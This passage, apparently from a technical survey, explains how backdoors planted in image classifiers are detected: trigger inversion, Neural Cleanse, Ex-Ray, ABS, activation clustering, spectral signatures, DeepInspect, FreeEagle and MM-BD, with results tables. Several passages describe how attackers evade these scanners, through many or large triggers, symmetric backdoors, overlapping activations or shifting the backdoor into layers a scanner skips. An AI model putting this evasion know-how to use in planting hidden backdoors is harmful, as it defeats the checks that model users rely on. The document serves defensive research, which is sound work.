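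The largest trigger the test can detect depends on the size of the patterns reconstructed for the clean classes. The limit was 18% of the image in the digit model and 39% in the YouTube Face model. Wang and colleagues explain that with more classes, a pattern must be larger to push all the others into one clean class, so a larger trigger can still fall well below the median. More classes therefore make real backdoors easier to separate, but also produce more false alarms at a fixed threshold.

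The MAD can tolerate several outliers, but each one raises it, so the test weakens as more classes are infected. In the worked example, one class has size 15 and an index of 5.8. If the classes with sizes 62, 70 and 75 also had size 15, the index for all four would be 3.2. If the class with size 78 did too, the median would fall between the two groups and the index would drop to 0.67.

In the road-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. The limits in the other models were 3 of 10 classes for digits, 24 of 65 for PubFig and 375 of 1,283 for YouTube Face. An attacker can often insert this many backdoors, since three of the four models could learn a separate trigger for every class without losing accuracy. In the YouTube Face model, however, the average attack success rate began to drop once more than 15.6% of the classes had a trigger.

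This failure is easier to notice than one caused by a large trigger. The search still reconstructed the correct trigger for each infected class, and all of these triggers were smaller than those of the clean classes. A plot of the sizes would therefore show two groups where a clean model has one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious user inspect the reconstructed triggers by eye. They also tried repairing every class regardless of its index, which reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83% in a road-sign model with all 43 classes infected.

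When one class has several triggers, the alarm is correct, because one small trigger is enough to make the class stand out. The list of trigger sizes does not show how many triggers the class has, so the user can find the others only by scanning the repaired model again, as with the nine white squares.

**Deeper networks.** Most of the models originally tested were small by today's standards. Qiu and colleagues used four larger architectures, with 19 to 152 layers, on two tasks, CIFAR-10 and road signs. For each of the eight combinations, they trained one clean and one backdoored model. The triggers covered only 3.5% of the image and worked on more than 99% of inputs. Neural Cleanse classified both models correctly in only one combination, the 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both models in two combinations and neither in the other five.

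The reconstructed triggers suggest why. As the networks became deeper, the triggers looked less like the planted patch and more like objects of the target class, as with the aeroplane on CIFAR-10. The size of such a pattern does not indicate whether the network has a backdoor. One pair of models per combination is too few to estimate error rates, but enough to show that detection can fail even when the trigger is small, fixed and universal.

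### Natural triggers

A clean class can have a very small trigger for reasons other than chance. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a publicly available clean ImageNet model. A patch of 25 × 25 pixels, resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, makes the model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The two birds look alike, so a few junco features are enough to change the classification. Liu and colleagues point out that such triggers cannot be eliminated entirely, because covering 80% of any picture with a junco would very probably make the model classify it as a junco too.

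Natural triggers were common in the second round of the TrojAI programme, where the models classified artificial road signs, some of which differed only in a small symbol at the centre. In one clean model, two classes were blue octagons, and a patch resembling one sign's symbol made the model classify the other sign as that one. Both Neural Cleanse and ABS, a scanner that looks for suspicious neurons before it reconstructs triggers, flagged this model as backdoored. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

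No size limit could separate the two kinds. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, to catch the largest, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. For the third round, the organisers pushed the classes further apart with adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered images. ABS then raised fewer false alarms. In the fourth round, they supplied only 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20, and false alarms increased again because it is easy to find a pattern that works on so few images.

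Whether an alarm about a natural trigger is false depends on what the user wants to know. Reese and colleagues note that a model may learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and that an attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody should blame a model or its maker because two birds look alike. They also argue that planted and natural triggers need different treatment. In five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models, they applied the same amount of unlearning to both kinds of trigger. The average size of planted triggers rose from 19 to 97, while that of natural triggers rose only from 25.8 to 60.2. Unlearning the natural triggers also reduced accuracy more.

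### Comparing the trigger's features with those of the classes

Ex-Ray, a method by Liu and colleagues, tests whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of the features that normally distinguish the two classes. A junco's beak on a hummingbird is such a feature, but a purple polygon on a road sign usually isn't.

The comparison takes place in a layer near the end of the network, because the same beak can appear anywhere in the pixels. Each filter in such a layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where in the image the filter responds. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of feature maps that accounts for the difference between two groups of images. It gives every map a weight between 0 (keep) and 1 (exchange) and requires two things of the weights:

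- exchanging the weighted maps must turn the answer for a hummingbird into "junco";
- the same exchange must turn the answer for a junco into "hummingbird".

The search starts with all weights at 1, which always swaps the answers, and then reduces their sum as far as it can. It needs both directions because a trigger can also work by suppressing the features that make a hummingbird recognisable, without adding any junco features.

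Ex-Ray computes one set of weights, *w*₁, for clean images of the two classes and another, *w*₂, for source images with and without the trigger. It treats the trigger as natural if the two sets overlap enough:

Σ min(*w*₁, *w*₂) > β · min(Σ*w*₁, Σ*w*₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. With five feature maps, suppose *w*₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with *w*₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5) has an overlap of 1.5, which equals the smaller of the two sums, so it is natural for any β. A trigger with *w*₂ = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has no overlap and counts as planted. Because the search is partly random, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each set of weights can do the other's job on more than 80% of the images. A model passes as clean if all of its triggers are natural.

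Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray on second-round TrojAI models with polygon triggers:

| Scanner | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 218 of 552 | 254 of 276 |
| ABS with Ex-Ray | 19 of 552 | 198 of 276 |
| Neural Cleanse | 332 of 552 | 180 of 252 |
| Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray | 73 of 552 | 127 of 252 |

Ex-Ray can only withdraw alarms, so removing false ones can also mean missing real backdoors. The trade-off is good for ABS, with 199 fewer false alarms and 56 more missed backdoors. Neural Cleanse detected fewer backdoored models to begin with, and with Ex-Ray it found only about half of them. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) report in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that, across three TrojAI rounds and a set of ImageNet models, Ex-Ray removed 78–100% of ABS's false alarms and increased missed backdoors by 0–30%. They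 recommend setting the first scanner to miss as few backdoors as possible and using Ex-Ray to remove the false alarms.

On the programme's hidden test models, Ex-Ray raised the ROC-AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the fourth. The researchers had tuned the settings on training models from the same rounds, so results will probably be worse on unfamiliar kinds of model. Ex-Ray added 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds ABS took alone.

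The errors follow from the method's assumption. In one backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two signs differed mainly in border color, red or white, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural. In a clean model with two nearly identical signs, almost any small disturbance changed the model's answer, and Ex-Ray classified one that resembled neither sign as a planted trigger. An attacker can also cut the trigger out of a picture of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with pieces of a dog picture. Ex-Ray detected every backdoored model when the piece had 80 or 120 pixels, but only 80% at 160 pixels and half at 200. The largest piece also made clean models classify 70% of images as dogs, so the attacker gained little by planting a backdoor.

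### Testing the reverse flip

Shen and colleagues' symmetry test distinguishes backdoors from naturally similar classes without access to feature maps. If a small patch turns hummingbirds into juncos because the birds look alike, a small patch should also turn juncos into hummingbirds. A planted backdoor normally works in only one direction. The scanner therefore reconstructs a trigger in each direction and compares their sizes. If the forward trigger has size 40 and the reverse one 45, the two classes are probably just similar, but if the reverse one has size 400, a backdoor is more likely.

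K-Arm compares the triggers for the two directions between a pair of classes to help decide which pairs to search further. Each pair's score is a ratio between the two directions. At first the score depends largely on how quickly each trigger shrinks, and later it approaches the size of the reverse trigger divided by that of the forward one. Adding this comparison raised K-Arm's accuracy by 9 to 14 percentage points in three TrojAI rounds.

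Shen and colleagues apply the test only to label-specific backdoors, because they think natural triggers rarely cause confusion when searching for universal backdoors. Even then, the test's reliability depends on which classes the attacker chooses. If an attacker plants a backdoor from hummingbirds to juncos, the trigger in that direction is small. The reverse trigger is also small because the birds look alike, so the pair looks natural. An attacker could create the same symmetry between dissimilar classes by planting a second backdoor from the target class back to the source class.

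## Finding a backdoor in a model's activations

A large trigger or a pair of similar classes can hide a backdoor from any test based on trigger size. The backdoor still has to produce its output through the network's neurons, so another group of methods looks for it in the activations. Some need the training data, which the attacker may have poisoned, while others need only the model and a few clean images.

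### Why a backdoor leaves traces

The backdoored digit reader labels both an ordinary 4 and a 7 with a white square as "4". Chen, Carvalho and colleagues point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) that it responds to the strokes of a 4 in the first image and to the strokes of a 7 together with the square in the second, so the activations should differ even though the label is the same. Training strengthens this difference. Tran, Li and Mądry explain in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that the trigger alone is enough to predict a poisoned image's label, so a network lowers its loss by amplifying that signal.

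Wang and colleagues measured this in their six backdoored models, using the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that a trigger affects most. These neurons are enough for the backdoor to work, since the attack still succeeded when the researchers set the rest of the layer to zero. In the digit reader, the top 1% is about five neurons. The table gives the average activation of the top 1%.

| Model | Clean images | With reconstructed trigger | With attacker's trigger | Reconstructed ÷ clean |
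|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 3.5 |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 6.3 |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 7.3 |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 3.6 |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 3.8 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 5.8 |

The attacker's trigger produces high activations partly because the researchers chose neurons that respond to it. The reconstructed trigger also raises these neurons' activations, to between 3.5 and 7.3 times their clean level, which is more informative. In the two Trojan Attack models, it raises them to only about half the level that the attacker's trigger does, which fits the poor match between the two patterns. The comparison covers only backdoored models. A natural trigger in a clean model may also raise a few neurons strongly, so high activations alone don't prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

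A few neurons are enough for the backdoor to work, but removing them does not disable it, because others carry the same signal. Wang and colleagues therefore had to prune 30% of the layer in the road-sign model. In the YouTube Face model, where the layer has only 160 neurons, pruning it until the attack success rate fell to 1.6% also reduced accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer, an earlier layer made up of filters, worked better. In all four BadNets models, removing at most 8% of that layer's neurons brought the attack success rate below 1% and reduced accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

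### Clustering the suspect training data

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, is for someone who has collected training data from untrusted sources and wants to find the poisoned examples. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of the second-to-last layer.
3. Group the records by class and compress each one to ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when each point has thousands of coordinates.
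4. Divide each class into two clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

*K*-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the user has to decide whether the split indicates a backdoor. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to do this.

The simplest method is to compare the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the clusters usually held 15% and 85% of the examples. Clean classes split more evenly, but two of the ten split 30 to 70. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) treats the smaller cluster as suspicious if it holds at most 35% of the class, which would have flagged both of those clean classes. A lower limit could miss poisoned classes, since a class of warning signs with 30% poison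 split 29 to 71, almost the same as the two clean classes.

The second option is the silhouette score, which measures how distinct the clusters are. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the other cluster. The score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over all points. A point with *a* = 2 and *b* = 4 scores 0.5, and a point equally far from both clusters scores 0. In the original tests, no clean class scored above 0.11, and eight of the ten poisoned classes scored at least 0.13. The other two scored 0.10 and 0.09. The second of these was the class of warning signs, which also scored 0.09 without any poison.

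The third option, which Chen and colleagues recommend, is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. If the examples are clean, the network should give most of them the label they already have. If they are, for example, stop signs that the attacker labelled as speed limits, it should classify many of them as stop signs. The score is the number of examples that keep their label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones, so a threshold of 1 separated them. The method also identifies the source class, but it requires training another network.

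With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. The method made no errors on a set of road signs or on movie reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". It also worked on a class that combined the digits 7, 8 and 9. The network never had to tell these digits apart, so their activations remained similar and *k*-means separated the poisoned images from the clean ones instead of separating the digits. These are older results from small networks with conspicuous triggers, and about a tenth or more of the target class had wrong labels.

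### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also examine the training data class by class, but they give every image a score instead of dividing the class into clusters. They look for the direction in which the activations vary most, expecting the poisoned images to lie far out along it. Let *R*(*x*) be the list of activations for image *x* and *R̄* the average list for its class. Subtracting *R̄* from every list and stacking the results gives a matrix, whose top singular vector *v* is the direction of greatest variation. The outlier score is

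τ(*x*) = ((*R*(*x*) − *R̄*) · *v*)²,

the squared distance from the average along that direction. The user assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned images per class, removes one and a half times that many images with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch.

The method depends on the poisoned images causing more variation than the natural differences within the class. Suppose a share ε of the class is poisoned, and the average activations of clean and poisoned images are a distance *d* apart. This separation adds ε(1 − ε)*d*² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If the natural variance is 1 in every direction and 5% of the images are poisoned, a distance of 10 adds 4.75, so *v* points almost exactly along that line. A distance of 3 adds only 0.43. In a real class, the natural variance is larger in some directions than in others, so when the poisoned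 images add this little, *v* may instead point along an ordinary difference, such as background colour.

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all clean images from nearly all poisoned ones if *d*² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest natural variance in any direction. The condition requires *d* to be at least about 11σ at 5% poison and about 24σ at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at smaller distances. It also shows why a smaller share of poisoned images is harder to find.

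The original experiments used CIFAR-10, with 5,000 clean images per class plus 250 or 500 poisoned ones in the target class. The triggers were a single pixel or a small X or L shape. In 9 of the 16 main runs, the method removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the trigger worked at most 0.8 percentage points more often than on a network trained on clean data. The worst run missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images. In every run that missed more than three, the original attack success rate was below 90%, which suggests that poisoned images are easier to find when the network has learned the backdoor well.

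The procedure cleans a dataset but does not determine whether the dataset was poisoned. With an assumed limit of 250, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, even though at least nine of the classes are clean. The largest singular value rises when a class is poisoned, from 1,017 to 1,884 for cats and from 1,194 to 1,613 for birds, but a user who has only the suspect data does not know what the value would be without the poison.

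### When poisoned and clean images have similar activations

Both methods assume that poisoned images stand apart from clean ones inside the network, and an attacker can try to prevent this. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images keep correct labels and do not visibly contain the trigger. The researchers tested spectral signatures on 800 images of the target class, 100 of them poisoned, which gave the defence the advantage of knowing the target class. The method flagged 135 images. For most pairs of source and target classes, none of the 135 was poisoned, and in the best case they included almost half of the 100 poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 17. For most pairs, the poisoned images therefore stood out less than clean ones, and lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped.

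Separation can also be poor when the labels are wrong. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as an example, although Tran and colleagues removed most poisoned images with such triggers. Natural triggers pose a different problem because no training image contains a planted pattern. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to sets of images with and without natural triggers. The silhouette scores of the two groups overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets containing triggered images.

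*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) concludes that activation-based detectors work against a broad range of attacks, but that an attacker who knows about them can deliberately make the activations of clean and poisoned inputs overlap. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists two further difficulties: triggers that differ from image to image and backdoors spread over many neurons. For weak signals, it describes estimating the average and natural variation with methods that outliers cannot easily distort.

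Researchers continue to use both statistics. The 2026 method for medical images combines them, converting each spectral score to a rank within its class so that scores from different classes are comparable. It can report only the images that fall into a suspiciously small cluster and also rank in the top 10% of their class. The evaluation includes datasets with no poison because the size limit on clusters does not eliminate false alarms. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses spectral scores in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and each participant scores its own images. In both cases, someone has access to the training data, which a customer who downloads a finished model usually lacks.

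### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), the scanner whose false alarms Ex-Ray was designed to remove, needs only the model and one clean image per class. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) took the idea from experiments that stimulate brain cells with an electric current. They assume that a backdoor lets at least one neuron push any input into the target class.

ABS runs the model on a clean image and records all activations. It then picks one neuron, holds the others in the same layer at their recorded values, and recomputes the outputs while varying the chosen neuron's activation. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image. Raising it to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, enough to change the model's answer. Calculating the exact curve of output against activation takes hours on a complex model, so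 ABS samples the curve and takes more samples where it bends.

ABS then ranks the neurons. For each class, it measures how far a neuron can raise that class's output on images of other classes, and keeps the smallest rise, since a universal backdoor should work on every image. The neuron's score is the highest class's value minus the second-highest. Suppose a neuron can raise the "car" output by 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 on three images, and the "truck" output by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5. The smallest rises are 0.9 and 0.1, so if no other class exceeds 0.1, the neuron scores 0.8. A neuron that detects wheels would probably raise both outputs and score lower.

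For each of the top ten neurons, ABS runs trigger inversion with a different objective from Neural Cleanse's. It searches for a small pattern that raises that neuron's activation while changing the rest of the layer as little as possible. ABS needs this step because setting a neuron's value directly doesn't show that any image could produce that value. In a clean model, the same image features usually affect many neurons at once, so a pattern that raises only one is hard to find. ABS then stamps the pattern on clean images that it didn't use in the search and measures how often the model classifies them as the target class.

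Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In all but one group of backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers succeeded on at least 90% of the test images. The exception was an object detector, at 77%. The highest rate in a clean model was 80%, for patterns that resembled deer antlers. On CIFAR-10, one image per class is only ten images, so these percentages are based on very few.

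The researchers also compared ABS with Neural Cleanse on the CIFAR-10 and road-sign models they had trained. With one image per class, they report that the triggers ABS reconstructed had an average success rate of 98–100%, while Neural Cleanse detected 7–33% of the models, or 60–78% when it had the whole training set. The comparison favours ABS because the two measures differ and because the triggers covered about 6% of the image. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger of up to 4% but only 40% of those at 6%. The results do support the narrower claim that ABS can work with far fewer images.

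Liu and colleagues then scanned 30 models from a public repository without knowing whether any had a backdoor. In one of 15 models that estimate a person's age, a small pattern moved 88% of test images into the 25–32 age group. The highest rate among the other 14 was 57%. They call the first model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". The evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion without access to the model's training history.

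### When the guilty neuron ranks too low

ABS never searches for a backdoor's trigger if the neuron that carries the backdoor is not among the top ten. Shen and colleagues found a backdoored model in the first TrojAI round where this neuron ranked 134th. Across the first four rounds, ABS classified 69% of models correctly on average. Shen and colleagues were presenting a competing scanner, but their team included the lead developer of ABS, so they probably used it correctly.

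ABS needs only one neuron that leads to a working trigger. In the original tests, between 2 and 8 of the top ten neurons did, depending on the kind of model, and their triggers worked about equally well. Gao and colleagues regard the assumption that a single neuron is enough as critical to the method. It fails if the backdoor requires several neurons to act together, because raising any one of them then has little effect.

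Liu and colleagues tried to defeat their own scanner, ABS, by adding a penalty when training models. They tested three penalties, one that encouraged the neurons in a layer to have similar activations and two that limited how much the trigger changed the activations. ABS still detected all the backdoored models, but it had to search from the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10. Forty would not have been enough for the TrojAI model, and every additional neuron requires another search. K-Arm works on candidates in short rounds instead of making a final choice early, so a candidate that starts badly can still get more rounds later.

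### Patterns across many neurons

A method that examines many neurons together can detect a backdoor without tracing it to a single neuron. *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) records which neurons tend to be active on the same inputs and studies the shape of the resulting network of connections. In backdoored models, it found unusual links between early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, and late layers close to the output. This fits the idea of a backdoor as a shortcut, since a fixed patch of pixels can determine the answer without the usual intermediate features. The differences between groups of clean and backdoored models were statistically significant, but the groups could still overlap too much for the method to classify a single model reliably.

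### Combining activations with trigger inversion

| Method | What it needs besides the model | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Suspect training data | Suspicious examples, the target class and sometimes the source class |
| Spectral signatures | Suspect training data and a limit on the number of poisoned examples | Examples to remove |
| ABS | One clean image per class | Suspicious neurons, a target class and a candidate trigger |
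| Neural Cleanse | Many clean images | Suspicious classes and candidate triggers |

Wang and colleagues considered searching for anomalies in the activations, but doubted that one rule would work across different networks. They therefore detected backdoors by trigger size and used activations only afterwards, to filter inputs and repair the model. In the TrojAI programme, which also focused on finished models, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach".

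Trigger reconstruction and activation analysis can still check each other. An analyst can prune the neurons whose activations a reconstructed trigger raises, then test whether the trigger stops working while accuracy on clean images stays high. If so, a limited group of neurons carries the effect. The evidence that a suspicious neuron is part of the backdoor is stronger once trigger inversion has found a pattern that activates it and also works as a trigger on new images.

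This agreement is only partly independent evidence, because two methods that look for strong shortcuts can both find a natural one. The deer antlers passed both stages of ABS, and in a separate test Neural Cleanse also produced an antler-like pattern for the deer class.

The training data can provide a different kind of evidence. In Chen and colleagues' road-sign test, the suspicious cluster of images labelled as speed limits consisted of stop signs with a Post-it note on them. If trigger inversion independently returns a yellow square for the speed-limit class, the user has the trigger, the target class and the mislabelled images that trained the network to associate them.

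## Scanning without clean images: model inversion and its cost

ABS and Neural Cleanse do not need the training data, but both need some clean images. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the maintainer of a platform where people share or sell models may have none. Developers often upload models without test images, and suitable replacements can be hard to find. The weights still contain information about the training images, and model inversion uses gradients to extract some of it.

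### Two uses of model inversion

The term "model inversion" comes from privacy research. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart described an attack that reconstructs an image of a class by gradient descent on the model's input. The attack succeeds if the result reveals something about the private training data, such as what a particular person looks like.

A scan uses the same optimisation to produce stand-ins, which are images or internal features that the model processes roughly as it would real ones. A synthetic face works even if it matches no real person. But more realistic stand-ins may reveal more about the training data, so a platform that scans private models should be careful about keeping or sharing them.

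### The objective and the price of realism

The simplest version starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the model gives a high probability to a chosen class. The result usually looks like noise to a person, because nothing in the objective asks for a natural image. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, which adds terms for realism. They developed it for compressing and retraining models without the original data, not for backdoor scanning. For an image *x* and a class *c*, it minimises

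ℓ(*c*, *f*(*x*)) + *a* · TV(*x*) + *b* · ‖*x*‖ + *d* · Σ (‖μ(*x*) − μ̂‖ + ‖σ²(*x*) − σ̂²‖).

The first term is the classification loss. TV(*x*), the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and ‖*x*‖ penalises extreme pixel values. The sum compares the mean μ and variance σ² of the activations at each layer with the values μ̂ and σ̂² from training. Many image networks store these training values in batch-normalisation layers, so the comparison requires no training images. Networks without such layers, including most vision transformers, do not store them.

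An optional further term rewards images that the original model and a second model, trained on the synthetic images, classify differently. This makes the synthetic set more varied.

| Term | Cost per step |
|---|---|
| Classification loss | One forward and one backward pass through the model |
| Total variation and pixel size | Almost nothing, since they use only the pixels |
| Activation statistics | No extra pass, but many images must run together to give a meaningful mean and variance |
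| Disagreement with a second model | A forward and a backward pass through the second model, plus its training |

The activation statistics add little computation to each step and greatly improve the images. Yin and colleagues trained a new CIFAR-10 classifier only on synthetic images from a model with 95.4% accuracy. The new classifier's accuracy was 13.6% when the images were made with the classification loss alone. Adding the pixel terms raised it to 30.0%, and adding the activation statistics raised it to 91.4%. On ImageNet, four other networks correctly classified 80–94% of the images made from one ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, but only 7–28% of those made without the activation statistics.

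Model inversion takes a lot of computation because it needs many steps. At ImageNet's usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, each batch of images needed 20,000 updates. With frozen weights, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so synthesising one image takes as much as classifying about 40,000.

### What a set for 1,000 classes would take

Yin and colleagues report that generating 215,000 images took 2,800 hours on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or about 47 seconds per image. They also describe a faster version that makes 2,000 updates at half the width and height, enlarges the image, and makes 1,000 more updates at full size. It produces 84 images in six minutes, or one every 4.3 seconds. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k.

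| Images per class | Total images | Hours on one V100, original version | Hours on one V100, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 65 | 6 |
| 50 | 50,000 | 650 | 60 |
| 215 | 215,000 | 2,800 | 260 |

A newer processor would need less time, and the work is easy to divide among several processors, but the number of images a scan needs has a larger effect on the total time. All 1,000 Neural Cleanse searches can use the same synthetic set, so a few images per class may be enough. Since other networks classify most of the images correctly, a platform could probably reuse one set for every model with the same classes.

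Images synthesised from a backdoored model for its target class may contain the trigger, because the trigger is an easy way to raise that class's score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this effect for detection in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*. They optimise random noise to raise the activations of hidden neurons, and find that the trigger can emerge in the result.

### DeepInspect: one generator for all classes

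*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) still assumes a small trigger but needs neither clean images nor a separate search for each class. It first synthesises images with Fredrikson and colleagues' method, which minimises 1 minus the probability of the chosen class, plus an optional term for anything else known about the images. Five images per class were enough in *DeepInspect*'s timing tests.

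They then train a generator, a second network that takes random noise and a target class and returns a trigger. The method adds the trigger to a synthetic image and runs the suspect model on the sum. Training lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

- a classification loss, which is low when the model gives the target class;
- an adversarial loss, meant to keep the altered image from looking artificial to the model;
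- max(0, ‖Δ‖₁ − threshold), which penalises a trigger Δ only when its L1 norm exceeds a chosen limit.

Chen, Fu and colleagues choose the weights so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time. For large images, the generator works in a compressed space, and a decoder trained on the synthetic images turns the generator's output into pixels.

DeepInspect uses the size of each class's trigger as its test statistic. It computes an anomaly index much like Neural Cleanse's, but takes the median absolute deviation only from classes below the median, because only small triggers are suspicious. With a threshold of 2, it made no errors on five backdoored models and their clean counterparts, which had between 10 and 2,622 classes. Five pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the result may not hold for other large models, where a threshold of 2 tends to cause false alarms.

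Training one generator saves time when there are many classes. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast as DeepInspect on digits and 1.2 times as fast on road signs, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a model with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast on models with 2,622. These times include synthesising the images. Even so, *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a later paper from the same team, lists a steep rise in running time on large models as DeepInspect's drawback.

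Chen, Fu and colleagues call the method black-box because they assume access only to the suspect model's output probabilities. However, they train the generator by gradient descent through that model. Someone without the weights would have to estimate the gradients from many queries.

### FreeEagle: features instead of images

FreeEagle avoids synthesising images altogether. It cuts the network in two, near the middle for small networks and around the tenth layer for those with more than 30. It then optimises the values that enter the later part. For each class *c*, it starts from random features *h* and minimises

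ℓ(*c*, *g*(*h*)) + 0.005 · ‖*h*‖,

where *g* is the later part of the network. If the cut follows a layer that outputs only positive values or zero, *h* must obey the same limit. The method does this twice per class and averages the results. It needs no terms for natural-looking pixels, and each pass runs through only part of the network, although in a 50-layer model that part is still most of it.

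Fu and colleagues reason that a backdoored network must give the trigger's features priority over those of the source class. This should leave a trace even without the trigger: features optimised for a source class also give the target class a slightly raised probability, perhaps 0.01 where another class gets 0.00001. FreeEagle records the probability that each class receives from the features of all the others and averages these values. If *v* is the list of averages, with first and third quartiles *Q*₁ and *Q*₃, the score is

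(max(*v*) − *Q*₃) / (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁).

If the quartiles are 0.002 and 0.004, a largest average of 0.006 gives a score of 1, and one of 0.024 gives 10. Naturally similar classes complicate the test. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the features of dogs raise the probability of the cat class, and a weak backdoor can lower the score by adding a second raised class. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score is from a typical clean score, 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale, and treats a large distance in either direction as suspicious.

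The table shows results from Fu and colleagues' tests with patch triggers, in which Neural Cleanse had clean images and FreeEagle had none. All false-positive rates were 5% or lower.

| Task | Classes | Universal: FreeEagle | Universal: Neural Cleanse | Label-specific: FreeEagle | Label-specific: Neural Cleanse | Seconds: FreeEagle | Seconds: Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 97% | 83% | 78% | 23% | 18 | 1,913 |
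| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98% | 90% | 71% | 7% | 81 | 4,412 |
| ImageNet subset | 20 | 99% | 75% | 74% | 0% | 602 | 6,041 |
| Road signs | 43 | 99% | 100% | 89% | 21% | 1,058 | 36,124 |

FreeEagle's advantage is largest for label-specific backdoors, because it examines how each class's features affect every other class instead of searching for a universal pattern. Scanning took between 2 and 30 seconds per class. At the rate measured on ImageNet, scanning 1,000 classes would take more than eight hours.

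The detection rates depend on thresholds that a user may be unable to set. For each combination of task and attack, Fu and colleagues chose the threshold using 30% of their models, each labelled as clean or backdoored. When they used one threshold for all tasks and attacks, FreeEagle detected 65% of backdoored models at a false-positive rate of 4%, and Neural Cleanse detected 28% at 5%. FreeEagle needs no images, but these rates required labelled models.

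An attacker can also move the backdoor into the part of the network that FreeEagle skips by training the early layers to turn triggered images into features of the target class. On road signs, this lowered the detection rate from 99% to 44% when the attacker and FreeEagle cut the network at the same layer. But with so few layers to work with, the attack succeeded only about 5% of the time.

### MM-BD: the largest margin

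Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, also start from noise but do not look for a trigger or a realistic image. They work with logits, the scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. For each class *c*, they search for the input with the largest margin,

*g*ᶜ(*x*) − max over *k* ≠ *c* of *g*ᵏ(*x*),

where *g*ᶜ is the logit of class *c*. The only restriction is that pixel values stay in their permitted range. The method runs gradient ascent from 30 random starts and keeps the largest margin.

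A simplified linear model shows why the target class should stand out. Let **w**ₛ and **w**ₜ be the weights for the source and target classes, and suppose that training gives every image a margin of at least τ. For a clean source image **x**, the source class wins by at least τ. With the trigger **v** added, the target class must win by at least τ. Adding the two conditions cancels **x** and leaves

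**w**ₜ · **v** − **w**ₛ · **v** ≥ 2τ.

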